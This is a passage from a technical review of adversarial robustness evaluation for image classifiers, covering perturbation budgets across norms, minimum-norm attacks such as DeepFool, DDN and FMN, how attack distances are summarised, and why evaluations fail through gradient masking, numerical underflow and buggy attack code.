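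Useful ℓ∞ budgets must be below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform gray, and no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this limit to show that the 70% accuracy reported at a budget of 0.7 in a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban could not be reliable. Images usually become useless well below the 0.5 limit. According to Carlini and colleagues, noise with an ℓ∞ size of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable.

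### Converting a budget from one norm to another

An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most ε × √d, reached when all d features change by ε. This gives the 1.74 mentioned earlier for CIFAR-10. The table compares it with the other standard budgets, assuming ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Images | Values per image | ℓ∞ budget | Longest ℓ2 perturbation it allows | Usual ℓ2 budget |
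|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 each allow perturbations that the other forbids. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single color value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ budget does. But the ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by 8/255, while the ℓ2 budget allows changes of that size to only 254 values, about 8% of the image. If the change is spread evenly over the whole image, the ℓ2 budget allows only about 2.3/255 per value.

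This limits what a result in one norm can guarantee in the other. If a CIFAR-10 classifier withstands every ℓ2 perturbation of an image up to 0.5, it also withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of that image up to 2.3/255, but it may still fail at 8/255. Withstanding every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255 guarantees resistance only to ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.031.

Linear classifiers are an exception. Risse and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's distances to the boundary in two norms differ by a constant factor that depends only on the weights. In the earlier example with weights 3 and 4, the ℓ∞ distance was always 5/7 of the ℓ2 distance. For a neural network, this ratio can vary from one input to another.

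### Does the true class survive?

A successful attack under a fixed budget counts as an error only because researchers assume that the correct label has not changed. Risse and colleagues checked the budgets by measuring the smallest distance between images from different classes. In ℓ∞, it was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs. They conclude that a budget of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST and impossible for the traffic signs.

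The conflict begins at half of these distances. If two images from different classes are 0.27 apart, the image halfway between them is 0.135 from each, and a classifier cannot give it both labels. The limits are therefore 0.44 for MNIST, 0.135 for CIFAR-10 and 0.035 for the traffic signs. The usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is far below the limit for CIFAR-10 but only just below the limit for the traffic signs.

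A budget can pass this test and still be too large, because the collection may not contain the nearest picture of another class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to create such pictures. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program slightly shifted or rotated digits of other classes to find the closest match, then used that match to alter the original within the budget. They also made some alterations by hand. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the people who labeled the result gave it the same new label.

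| ℓ∞ budget | Automated changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At the standard MNIST budget, people saw a different digit in about a quarter of the altered images. A classifier that kept the old label on those images would be counted as robust even though its answer was wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a valid mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy, measured against the original labels, for every perturbation up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand.

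On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their record-setting network with AutoAttack at 8/255. It mislabeled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labeled the attacked versions of these images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, and in 39% of those, most of the human labelers made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

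They also estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set, assuming they would correctly label every image the network got right. This suggests that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255, but the exact ceiling is uncertain because the labelers were few and belonged to the research team. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny, and the reported scores imply that people mislabeled more than a tenth of the same 2,629 images before the attack.

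The result may not hold for ordinary networks at the same budget. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on other networks. A robust network ignores many faint patterns, so an attacker may have to draw something that resembles the wrong class. If so, the standard budget becomes less suitable as defenses improve.

### The case for keeping norm budgets

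A budget in a stated norm makes a claim of robustness testable, because anyone can measure a perturbation against it. If a developer claims that a classifier resists perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, one successful perturbation with a norm of 1.4 refutes the claim, provided the claim covers that input. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack should respect the limits in the claim. A successful perturbation with a small ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm of 2 may reveal a real weakness, but it does not refute the developer's claim because it exceeds the ℓ2 limit.

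Results can't be compared meaningfully without a shared limit on perturbation size, because an attacker allowed larger perturbations will nearly always do better. Standard budgets let researchers compare a network from 2017 with one from 2026, even if nobody would choose a budget of exactly 8/255 today.

A measure that matched human judgment would be better, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is very hard to build. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could label any new image by finding the nearest labeled example. Building such a distance is therefore at least as hard as solving the original classification problem. Bartoldson and colleagues propose the more modest step of keeping the norm and removing the images that people can no longer recognize.

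## How do attacks find and report the smallest perturbation?

A minimum-norm attack produces a distance for each input instead of a yes or a no. It searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the label wrong:

minimize ‖δ‖p, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ within [0,1]

Here f gives the classifier's label and y is the correct label. In a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t, where t is the wrong class the attacker chose.

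A minimum-norm attack minimizes the size of the perturbation under the constraint that the classifier gives a wrong label, and this constraint makes the search harder. PGD can project a perturbation that exceeds a size limit back within the limit, but there is no similarly simple way to find the nearest point that a neural network misclassifies. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) therefore calls the fixed-budget problem the easier of the two. Minimum-norm attacks differ mainly in how they deal with this difficulty.

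### Replacing the condition with a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues dropped the condition and minimized a weighted sum instead:

c × ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

One attack repeats its search with different values of the constant c to find an adversarial example close to the original input. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. A neural network's loss generally isn't convex, so the result is an approximation.

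Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the other term and changed the loss:

‖δ‖₂² + c × max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, 0)

The second term is their loss from earlier with κ = 0, often called the margin loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that once this loss reaches zero, the attack only reduces the distance. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so an attack using it would keep trying to raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong class.

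In the linear example, c determines whether the attack reaches the boundary. Input B has a score of 0.7 and lies 0.14 from the boundary in ℓ2. If the attacker moves it a distance r straight toward the boundary, the sum to minimize is r² + c × max(0.7 − 5r, 0). For any c below 0.056, the minimum is at r = 2.5c, which is short of the boundary, so the attack fails. For larger values, the minimum is at the boundary. The threshold is 0.028 for input A and 0.112 for input C.

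A c that is too large does no harm in this example, but in a neural network it makes the first steps go wherever the loss falls fastest, with little regard for distance, and the search can end at a part of the boundary far from the input. When Carlini and Wagner varied c on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. They therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works for each input. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best that any c gave, and in 98% it was within 30%.

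This search takes a lot of computation because the best value of c varies widely. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000.

The choice of loss also affects the distances. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. With random targets, cross-entropy and the margin loss both always succeeded, but cross-entropy gave perturbations about a quarter larger on average. Carlini and Wagner explain that the probability of the target class hardly changes near the original image, so c has to be enormous for the search to make progress. Near the closest adversarial example, the slope is about 500,000 times steeper, so the same c is far too large.

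The penalty method needs a further modification for ℓ∞ because a gradient step reduces only the largest change and leaves another that is almost as large. The two can swap places on the next step, and the search then alternates between them without progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

### Repeating the linear calculation

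DeepFool has no constant to tune. It treats the network as linear around the current point, applies the formula for linear classifiers, moves to the predicted boundary and repeats until the label changes. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, this usually took fewer than three rounds.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class. It divides the gap between the predicted class's logit and the wrong class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. For example, the cat image might have logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "ship", which gives gaps of 0.5 for "dog" and 3.0 for "ship". If the gradient differences have lengths of 2 and 20, the estimated distances are 0.25 for "dog" and 0.15 for "ship". DeepFool therefore moves the image toward "ship", even though "dog" has the higher logit.

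Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. For example, suppose that the score at a distance r from the input, in the best direction, is 0.5 − r − r². The slope at the start is −1, so the linear estimate of the distance is 0.5. The score there is −0.25, so the label has already changed, and DeepFool stops without looking for a smaller perturbation. But the score reaches zero at about 0.37, so the perturbation is more than a third larger than necessary.

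### Adjusting the size after each success or failure

Rony and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), does go back. It keeps a current length for the perturbation, starting at 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a gradient step that raises the loss.
2. If the current input already gets a wrong label, cut the length by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly that length, and clip any values outside the valid range.

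At the end, DDN returns the shortest perturbation that worked. For input B, which is 0.14 from the decision boundary, the length first rises to 1.05 because the unaltered input has the right label. After 39 cuts of 5% each, the length is 0.142, which still flips the label. The next cut, to 0.135, fails, so the length increases by 5% to 0.1417. Each pair of one cut and one increase multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search gets closer to 0.14. In a neural network, the gradient steps also improve the perturbation's direction.

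DDN needs far less computation than the penalty method. On a CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack used about 36,000 gradient computations to reach a median distance of 0.145, while DDN reached 0.133 with 100. On MNIST, the penalty method still found slightly smaller perturbations, with a mean of 1.40 compared with 1.46 for DDN.

DDN works only in ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. FMN shrinks a perturbation that is too long but does not stretch one that is too short, because stretching hampers the search in the sparse norms.

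FMN also chooses its starting size differently. Until the first success, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient, as in the linear example. For input B in ℓ2, this immediately gives 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. After the first success, FMN raises or lowers the limit by a percentage that falls toward 0.01%, so the swings around the boundary get smaller.

### Making a count smooth enough for gradients

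Gradient methods struggle with ℓ0 because it is a count. If an attacker changes a pixel by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the count stays the same, so its slope gives no direction. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth sum in which each feature contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

In the smooth sum that σ-zero uses to approximate ℓ0 size, a change of 0.3 contributes 0.99, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09 and an unchanged feature contributes nothing. Minimizing this sum alone tends to leave many tiny changes, each of which adds 1 to the true ℓ0 size. σ-zero therefore resets all changes below a threshold to zero after every step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises when the classifier's label is wrong and falls when it is right.

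Cinà and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Carmon et al. from the earlier AutoAttack comparison. Their attack needed to change a median of 11 of the 3,072 color values in an image, compared with 26 for FMN.

### Starting from the far side

The attacks above normally start at the original input. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the classifier already puts in another class, such as the nearest one in the test set. A binary search between this image and the original finds a point on the decision boundary. The attack then follows the boundary toward the original. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate the boundary's direction and calculates the short move along it that most reduces the distance to the original. Brendel and colleagues expected gradients to be more reliable near the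 boundary than around the original input, where some defenses flatten them.

The new attack's advantage in ℓ2 depended heavily on the network. It was largest on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, where the new attack's median ℓ2 distance was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.59 for DDN. On an MNIST network defended by distillation, the median was 1.07 for the new attack and 1.09 for Carlini and Wagner's.

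The 2019 result was a real advance, but the drop from 3.24 to 1.15 also depended on how the older attack was set up, so it overstates the new method's contribution. Rony and colleagues had measured a median perturbation of 2.11 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on a published version of Mądry's network, allowing up to 90,000 steps. Pintor and colleagues later measured 4.22 for the same attack with a much shorter search. With about 1,000 queries per run, they measured 1.34 for the attack of Brendel and colleagues and 1.23 for FMN.

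### Every distance is an upper bound

The size of a successful perturbation found by an attack is an upper bound on the minimum, because the search may have missed a smaller one. For example, if an attack flips a label with a perturbation of size 1.15, the smallest successful perturbation has a size of 1.15 or less. Ruling out anything smaller takes a mathematical proof.

Rony and colleagues' results show how loose these bounds can be. On Mądry's MNIST network, the mean distance was 2.08 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.84 for DDN. Taking the shortest perturbation that any of three attacks had found for each image lowered the mean to 1.69. Even the best single attack had overestimated the distance for many images.

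The distances from one run also give the success rate at every budget ε, which is the share of inputs with a distance of ε or less. If an attack finds ℓ∞ distances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for inputs A, B and C, it succeeds on one of the three at a budget of 0.07, two at 0.12 and all three at 0.25. A fixed-budget attack would normally need a separate run for each budget.

Rony and colleagues used their three sets of distances to calculate accuracy at different budgets without running further attacks. Mądry's network had an accuracy of 67.3% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and 38.6% at 2.0. These figures are upper estimates of robust accuracy because the distances are upper bounds on the smallest perturbations. A year later, the median of 1.15 meant that at least half of the tested inputs had an adversarial example within that distance. Accuracy on the tested inputs at a budget of 1.5 was therefore at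 most 50%, well below the earlier 67.3%.

### What the mean and the median do with failures

Researchers usually summarize the distances in one number, which requires a rule for inputs on which the attack found nothing. Consider three attacks on the same five inputs, all correctly classified beforehand:

| | Attack P | Attack Q | Attack R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances found | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2 |
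| Failures | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean over successes | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Median, failures counted as infinite | 0.3 | 0.3 | infinite |

R has the smallest mean perturbation, even though it succeeded on no input where P failed. R failed on the inputs that need the largest perturbations, and leaving those inputs out lowers its mean. Carlini and Wagner, like Rony and colleagues, report means over successes only, so readers also have to look at the success rate.

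In one of Rony and colleagues' tests on MNIST, each attack had to make the classifier assign every image to the target class that was hardest for that attack. DDN succeeded every time, with a mean distance of 2.601. A shortened version of Carlini and Wagner's attack had almost the same mean distance, 2.606, but succeeded only 31.7% of the time.

The median can include failures because it depends only on the order of the distances. Like Foolbox 2.3, Pintor and colleagues assign a distance of zero to an input that is already misclassified and infinity to a failed attack. The median is then the budget at which half of all inputs are misclassified. As with the mean, the zeros tend to lower the median for a less accurate classifier.

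If more than half of the attacks fail, the median perturbation size is infinite. Cinà and colleagues got this result when they ran the boundary-following attack of Brendel and colleagues on the Carmon network with its default starting procedure, which succeeded on only 14.7% of images. When they instead supplied an image with a wrong label as the starting point, the attack always succeeded and the median was 16 color values. The infinite median came from failed starts, so it was not evidence that the network was robust.

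The median also doesn't reflect how bad the failures are when an attack fails on fewer than half of the inputs. P and Q have the same median, although Q failed on two inputs that P flipped. On another CIFAR-10 network, the default version of the same attack failed on 41% of images but still had a finite median of 33.

Rony and colleagues keep the median finite by assigning each failed attack the distance from the original image to a uniform gray image. But if most attacks fail, the median mainly measures how far the test images are from gray.

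### Distance relative to the input

The same ℓ2 distance is a larger change to a small image than to a large photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore divide the length of each perturbation that fools the network by the length of the input, ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, and average the result over the test set. They got 0.2 for one MNIST network and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network.

Szegedy and colleagues corrected for size differently, dividing the perturbation's ℓ2 length by the square root of the number of pixels. A value of 0.058 for a 784-pixel digit corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. With this measure, the same perturbation has the same value on a dark image as on a bright one with the same number of pixels. Dividing by the image's own ℓ2 length gives a larger value on the dark image, because that image has a shorter length.

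Dividing the perturbation's size by the image's size does not settle how to count images on which an attack fails. No budget was enough for the fast gradient sign method to change the classification of every image, so for it Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest budget that caused 90% of the data to be misclassified.

### Frequency and severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed a pair of measures. Let ρ(x) be the ℓ∞ distance from an input x to the nearest point with a different predicted label:

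- Adversarial frequency at ε is the share of inputs with ρ(x) ≤ ε.
- Adversarial severity at ε is the mean of ρ(x) over those inputs only.

Frequency is the success rate at one budget, where any change of label counts as a success. Severity measures how close the adversarial examples within that budget are to the original inputs, and a smaller value means a less robust classifier. With ε = 0.5, attacks P and Q in the table both give a frequency of 60% and a severity of 0.2. Attack R gives a frequency of 40% and a severity of 0.15.

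Both measures treat failures and distances above ε alike, so neither becomes infinite as long as at least one input has a distance within ε. Missing adversarial examples or overestimating their distances can only lower the frequency, which makes the network look more robust, but it can raise or lower the severity. R makes the adversarial examples look more severe than P does only because it missed one at a distance of 0.3.

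Bastani and colleagues compared two attacks on an MNIST network and showed how much the measured frequency of adversarial examples depends on the attack. Their own method searches only the region around each input where the network is exactly linear, using linear programming. At a budget of 20 brightness steps out of 255, it found adversarial examples for 7.15% of inputs, while Szegedy and colleagues' method found them for only 1.32%.

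They then trained the network further on adversarial examples from Szegedy's method. The frequency fell by a quarter, to 0.99%, when measured with that method, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the stronger one. The training had made the network more resistant to one attack's examples without making it much more robust.

### Which formulation suits a security test?

A minimum-norm attack moves the input barely across the decision boundary, but a real attacker may want a safer margin. In their work on malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues therefore looked for the input that the classifier would misclassify with the highest confidence within a perturbation budget.

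Rounding can also undo a borderline success. Bastani and colleagues found that 8.3% of the adversarial digits from Szegedy's method no longer fooled the classifier after pixels were rounded to whole brightness steps, even though the attack had required the wrong label's logit to lead by a small margin. After rounding, Carlini and Wagner adjusted pixels one at a time until the label was wrong again.

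The argument for minimum-norm attacks is that classifiers need to be tested at more than one budget. *Wild Patterns*, by Biggio and Roli, recommends simulating attacks of increasing strength. In its example of two hypothetical classifiers, one is more accurate on unaltered inputs but loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger, so the better choice depends on the attack strength. Pintor and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, argue that minimum-norm attacks are better suited to measuring robustness because a single run gives the accuracy at any budget.

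When any wrong label counts as success, an adversarial example exists within a budget exactly when the smallest successful perturbation fits within that budget. In practice, the choice between searching for the smallest perturbation and searching within a fixed budget then depends on which search works better and how many queries it needs. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD at fixed budgets on two ImageNet networks, and FMN's success rate was higher in five of six cases and equal in the other. But a tester who cares about only one budget can stop at the first success within it, which reduced σ-zero's average number of queries on the Carmon network from 2,000 to 650 at a budget of 24 color values.

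The argument about confident errors still applies, because a curve built from minimum distances counts every borderline success. For a malware detector whose operator can move the threshold, a fixed-budget attack that maximizes confidence is a more realistic test. A minimum-norm attack can approximate that test if the tester requires the wrong class's logit to lead by a set margin, as Carlini and Wagner do with κ. Each distance is then the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error by at least that margin, and each new margin requires another run.

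## Why do some attacked inputs keep their predicted label?

If an attack leaves 300 of 1,000 labels unchanged, all 300 look the same in the results, but they can have three different causes:

- No adversarial example exists within the budget. Input C in the linear example keeps its label at a budget of 0.12 for this reason.
- An adversarial example exists, but the search missed it.
- The search found an adversarial example, but the software did not return it or the researcher did not count it.

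Only the first cause is evidence of robustness. The other two are faults in the evaluation that make the classifier's accuracy under attack look too high. Confirming the first cause for a neural network requires a mathematical proof, which is often infeasible, so researchers mostly look for signs that the search or the software failed.

### Four searches on one feature

A classifier with a single feature is enough to show how a search that relies on local slopes can fail. Suppose that changing the feature by r gives the score

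s(r) = 0.3 − 8r + 40r²

and that the label is right if the score is zero or more. The score is negative for every r between 0.05 and 0.15, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 has plenty of adversarial examples to find. Each search below starts at r = 0 and moves in whichever direction lowers the score.

| Search | Final change | Final score | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Right |
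| 10 steps of 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.044 | Right |
| 10 steps of 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.044 | Right |
| 10 steps of 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Wrong |

The single step is the fast gradient sign method. The slope at the start is −8, so a linear approximation predicts a score of −1.3 at the edge of the budget. But the actual score falls and then rises again, and the step overshoots the whole region of adversarial examples. With a budget of only 0.1, the same method would have succeeded.

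With steps of 0.004, the search moves in the right direction but stops too early, and three more steps would have been enough. Steps of 0.08 are too large. The search alternates between 0.08, where the predicted label is wrong, and 0.16, where it is correct, and happens to be at 0.16 after ten steps.

A search can also settle in a local minimum. If the score falls from 0.3 to 0.1, rises to 0.4 and only then drops below zero, a search that takes small steps gets stuck at 0.1. Random starting points help because some lie beyond the rise. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least 10 has worked well in earlier studies.

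No fixed number of steps is sure to be enough for every network. At a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that needed a million. They advise doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise.

### When the gradient is useless

Some attacked inputs keep their predicted label because the network's gradients don't help the attack find adversarial examples, even though they exist. This is called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as a mismatch between the local gradient direction and the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

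Developers can cause gradient masking unintentionally. Carlini and colleagues note that a weak form of adversarial training can defeat the one-step attack this way. The network's gradients around each image end up pointing in a direction that doesn't help the attack, but adversarial examples still exist.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three kinds of useless gradient, following earlier work by Athalye et al. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, stochastic gradients depend on randomness in the model at each prediction, and vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use.

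A component that rounds every color value to one of eight levels would shatter the gradient. A slight change to a value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the component normally to compute the output but computes the gradient as if the component passed its input through unchanged. This works well if the component's output stays close to its input, as it does with rounding or removing noise.

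Attackers use expectation over transformation (EoT) on models with random components, averaging the loss or its gradient over many random draws. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the random choices to a single value. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is causing the failure.

In the 2024 re-evaluation of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense, a plot of the loss around an input was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum, so randomness was only part of the problem. According to the re-evaluation, this simple plot would have been strong evidence against the original robustness claim.

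### A logit lead of 120

Rounding inside the computer can also mask a gradient. Consider a network with two classes and an image of a cat that gets logits of 70 for "cat" and −50 for "dog", a lead of 120. Suppose that brightening one pixel changes the "cat" logit at a rate of −3 and the "dog" logit at a rate of +2. With two classes, the formula that Croce and Hein give for the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes

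slope = (p(cat) − 1) × (−3) + p(dog) × 2 = 5 × p(dog)

The probability of "dog" is 1 / (1 + e¹²⁰), or about 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³, so the slope is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵². It is positive, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. But the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and the computer therefore stores the slope as zero. The same happens for every other pixel with slopes of ordinary size.

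PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of the slope, so a small slope alone would not stop the attack. But rounding the slope to zero removes its sign too, so the image never changes.

A loss on the logits avoids the problem. The margin loss is the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit. Its slope is 2 − (−3) = 5 however far "cat" leads, so the attack brightens the pixel by a full step. The attacker can also keep the cross-entropy and divide all logits by 120, which reduces the lead to 1 without changing any predicted label. The probability of "dog" is then 0.27, and the slope of the loss with respect to the pixel is about 0.011.

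At a lead of about 17, the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1. The first term of the formula then becomes zero, which removes the information on how to lower the "cat" logit. The probability of "dog" rounds to zero only once the lead exceeds about 104.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rescales the logits before every step by a factor chosen to keep rounding errors small. In its experiments, one CIFAR-10 network, trained with a method called neural level sets, kept an accuracy of 79.12% under 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy, but only 40.07% with the margin loss and 40.12% with the rescaled cross-entropy. On all the other networks, the results with the cross-entropy and the margin loss were within 3 percentage points of each other. Rounding is therefore rarely a problem among these networks,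 but its effect is very large where it occurs.

### Masking without a defense

Ordinary networks can have zero gradients too, although researchers first found them in networks built to resist attacks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that some networks became extremely confident. One image got logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and its gradient was zero. The difference of 97.8 between the logits gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. A 32-bit number can be that small, but only with reduced precision, and the computed probability was zero.

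They then attacked 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles with APGD at several ℓ∞ budgets. The DLR loss needs a third class, so they kept only its numerator, which makes it a margin loss. The table gives the accuracy of two networks of the same type, one trained on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles and the other trained on ambiguous marks as well.

| Training images and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
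|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, margin loss | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| With ambiguous, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous, margin loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255 an attacker can turn a blank bubble into a filled one, so no classifier can keep 100% or even 64% of its labels. The second network's cross-entropy results can't be robust accuracies either, because they rise with the budget. Without the larger budgets, a reader might have concluded from the first network's 100% at 8/255 that the attack had failed, although the margin loss also gives 100% there.

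### Attacking the wrong model

An attacker who can't compute gradients through some part of a defense may leave that part out, attack the rest and hope that the altered inputs also fool the full model. When Das et al. tested a defense that compresses images with JPEG before classifying them, for example, they ran DeepFool on the network without the compression. DeepFool stops just beyond the decision boundary, so the compression can easily undo its perturbations.

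An unchanged label in such a test shows only that the perturbation did not transfer to the complete model. An attack on the complete model might have found a different perturbation that changes the label. Carlini and colleagues consider it essential to give the attack access to the full defense and to adapt the attack's loss function to that defense.

### Successes that the software discarded

In the one-feature example, the search with steps of 0.08 reached a misclassified point five times but ended on a correctly classified one. A program that returns only the last point will report a failure.

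*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found this mistake in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The affected versions include Foolbox 3.3.3 and ART 1.11.0. Nobody knows how many published robustness figures are too high as a result, but the paper recommends re-evaluating every defense tested with this code.

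The error can be large. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluation of one CIFAR-10 defense, its accuracy under attack was 67%. On 23% of the images, PGD had found an adversarial example and then moved away from it. Counting those successes would have lowered the accuracy to about 44% with the same search.

AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless in an ordinary test, but it can distort a test in which researchers try the returned images on another model, because an unaltered image is unlikely to fool that model.

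### Six failures and their warning signs

Pintor and colleagues sorted the failures of gradient attacks into six types. For each type, they defined a remedy and an indicator that a program can check.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The input gradient is zero, or the software cannot compute it | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | At 100 random points very close to the input, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | EoT |
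| Implementation error | The last point has the right label, but an earlier one had a wrong label | Return the best point of the whole search |
| Non-converging attack | The last 10 steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Non-adaptive attack | The altered input fools the substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the defense in the attack |
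| Unreachable misclassification | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | A loss that leads the search away from the dead end |

Only two of the indicators need a numerical threshold. The 10% rule uses random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the input. If the loss is 2.0 at the input and differs from that by 0.3 on average at those points, the variation is 15% and the indicator fires. For the 1% rule, suppose the best loss improves by 8 over 100 steps, including 0.2 over the last ten. Those ten steps account for 2.5% of the improvement, so the attack has not converged.

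The group chose low thresholds because missing a flawed evaluation is worse than raising a false alarm. The exact value of the 10% threshold matters little, because the average variation was 41% and 100% for the two defenses with noisy gradients and at most about 3% for the other models.

Before a full run, a tester looks for shattered and stochastic gradients on a small random sample, since either would make the run pointless. After the run, the tester checks for discarded successes, convergence and transfer, and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If it still fails, the tester tries an attack without a budget on a small sample. The last two remedies in the table are hard to automate because someone has to understand the defense well enough to design a new loss or substitute model.

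### Seven defenses, attacked again

Pintor and colleagues tested the method on seven published defenses. They repeated the original attacks, applied the remedies and also ran APGD with two loss functions. Each figure below is accuracy under attack on 100 images, so one percentage point is one image.

| Defense | Main fault in the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
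|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients of zero | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random transformations | Random gradients | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neighborhood detector | Steps too small | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Wrong model attacked | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
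| Deep neural rejection | Steps too small | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

(For the original attack on the JPEG defense, the paper gives 74% in its main text and 85% in its appendix.)

The repairs were often simple. For defensive distillation, the repaired attack computed the loss from the logits instead of the softmax probabilities. For the diverse ensemble, a set of networks trained to differ from one another, the attack needed only 100 steps instead of 10. The original ten steps of 0.003 could change an input by at most 0.03, just short of the 0.031 budget.

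The neighborhood detector rejects an input if the model's decision changes in a suspicious way near that input. Its creators had used a version of PGD that multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign. The gradients were tiny, so the attack hardly changed the inputs.

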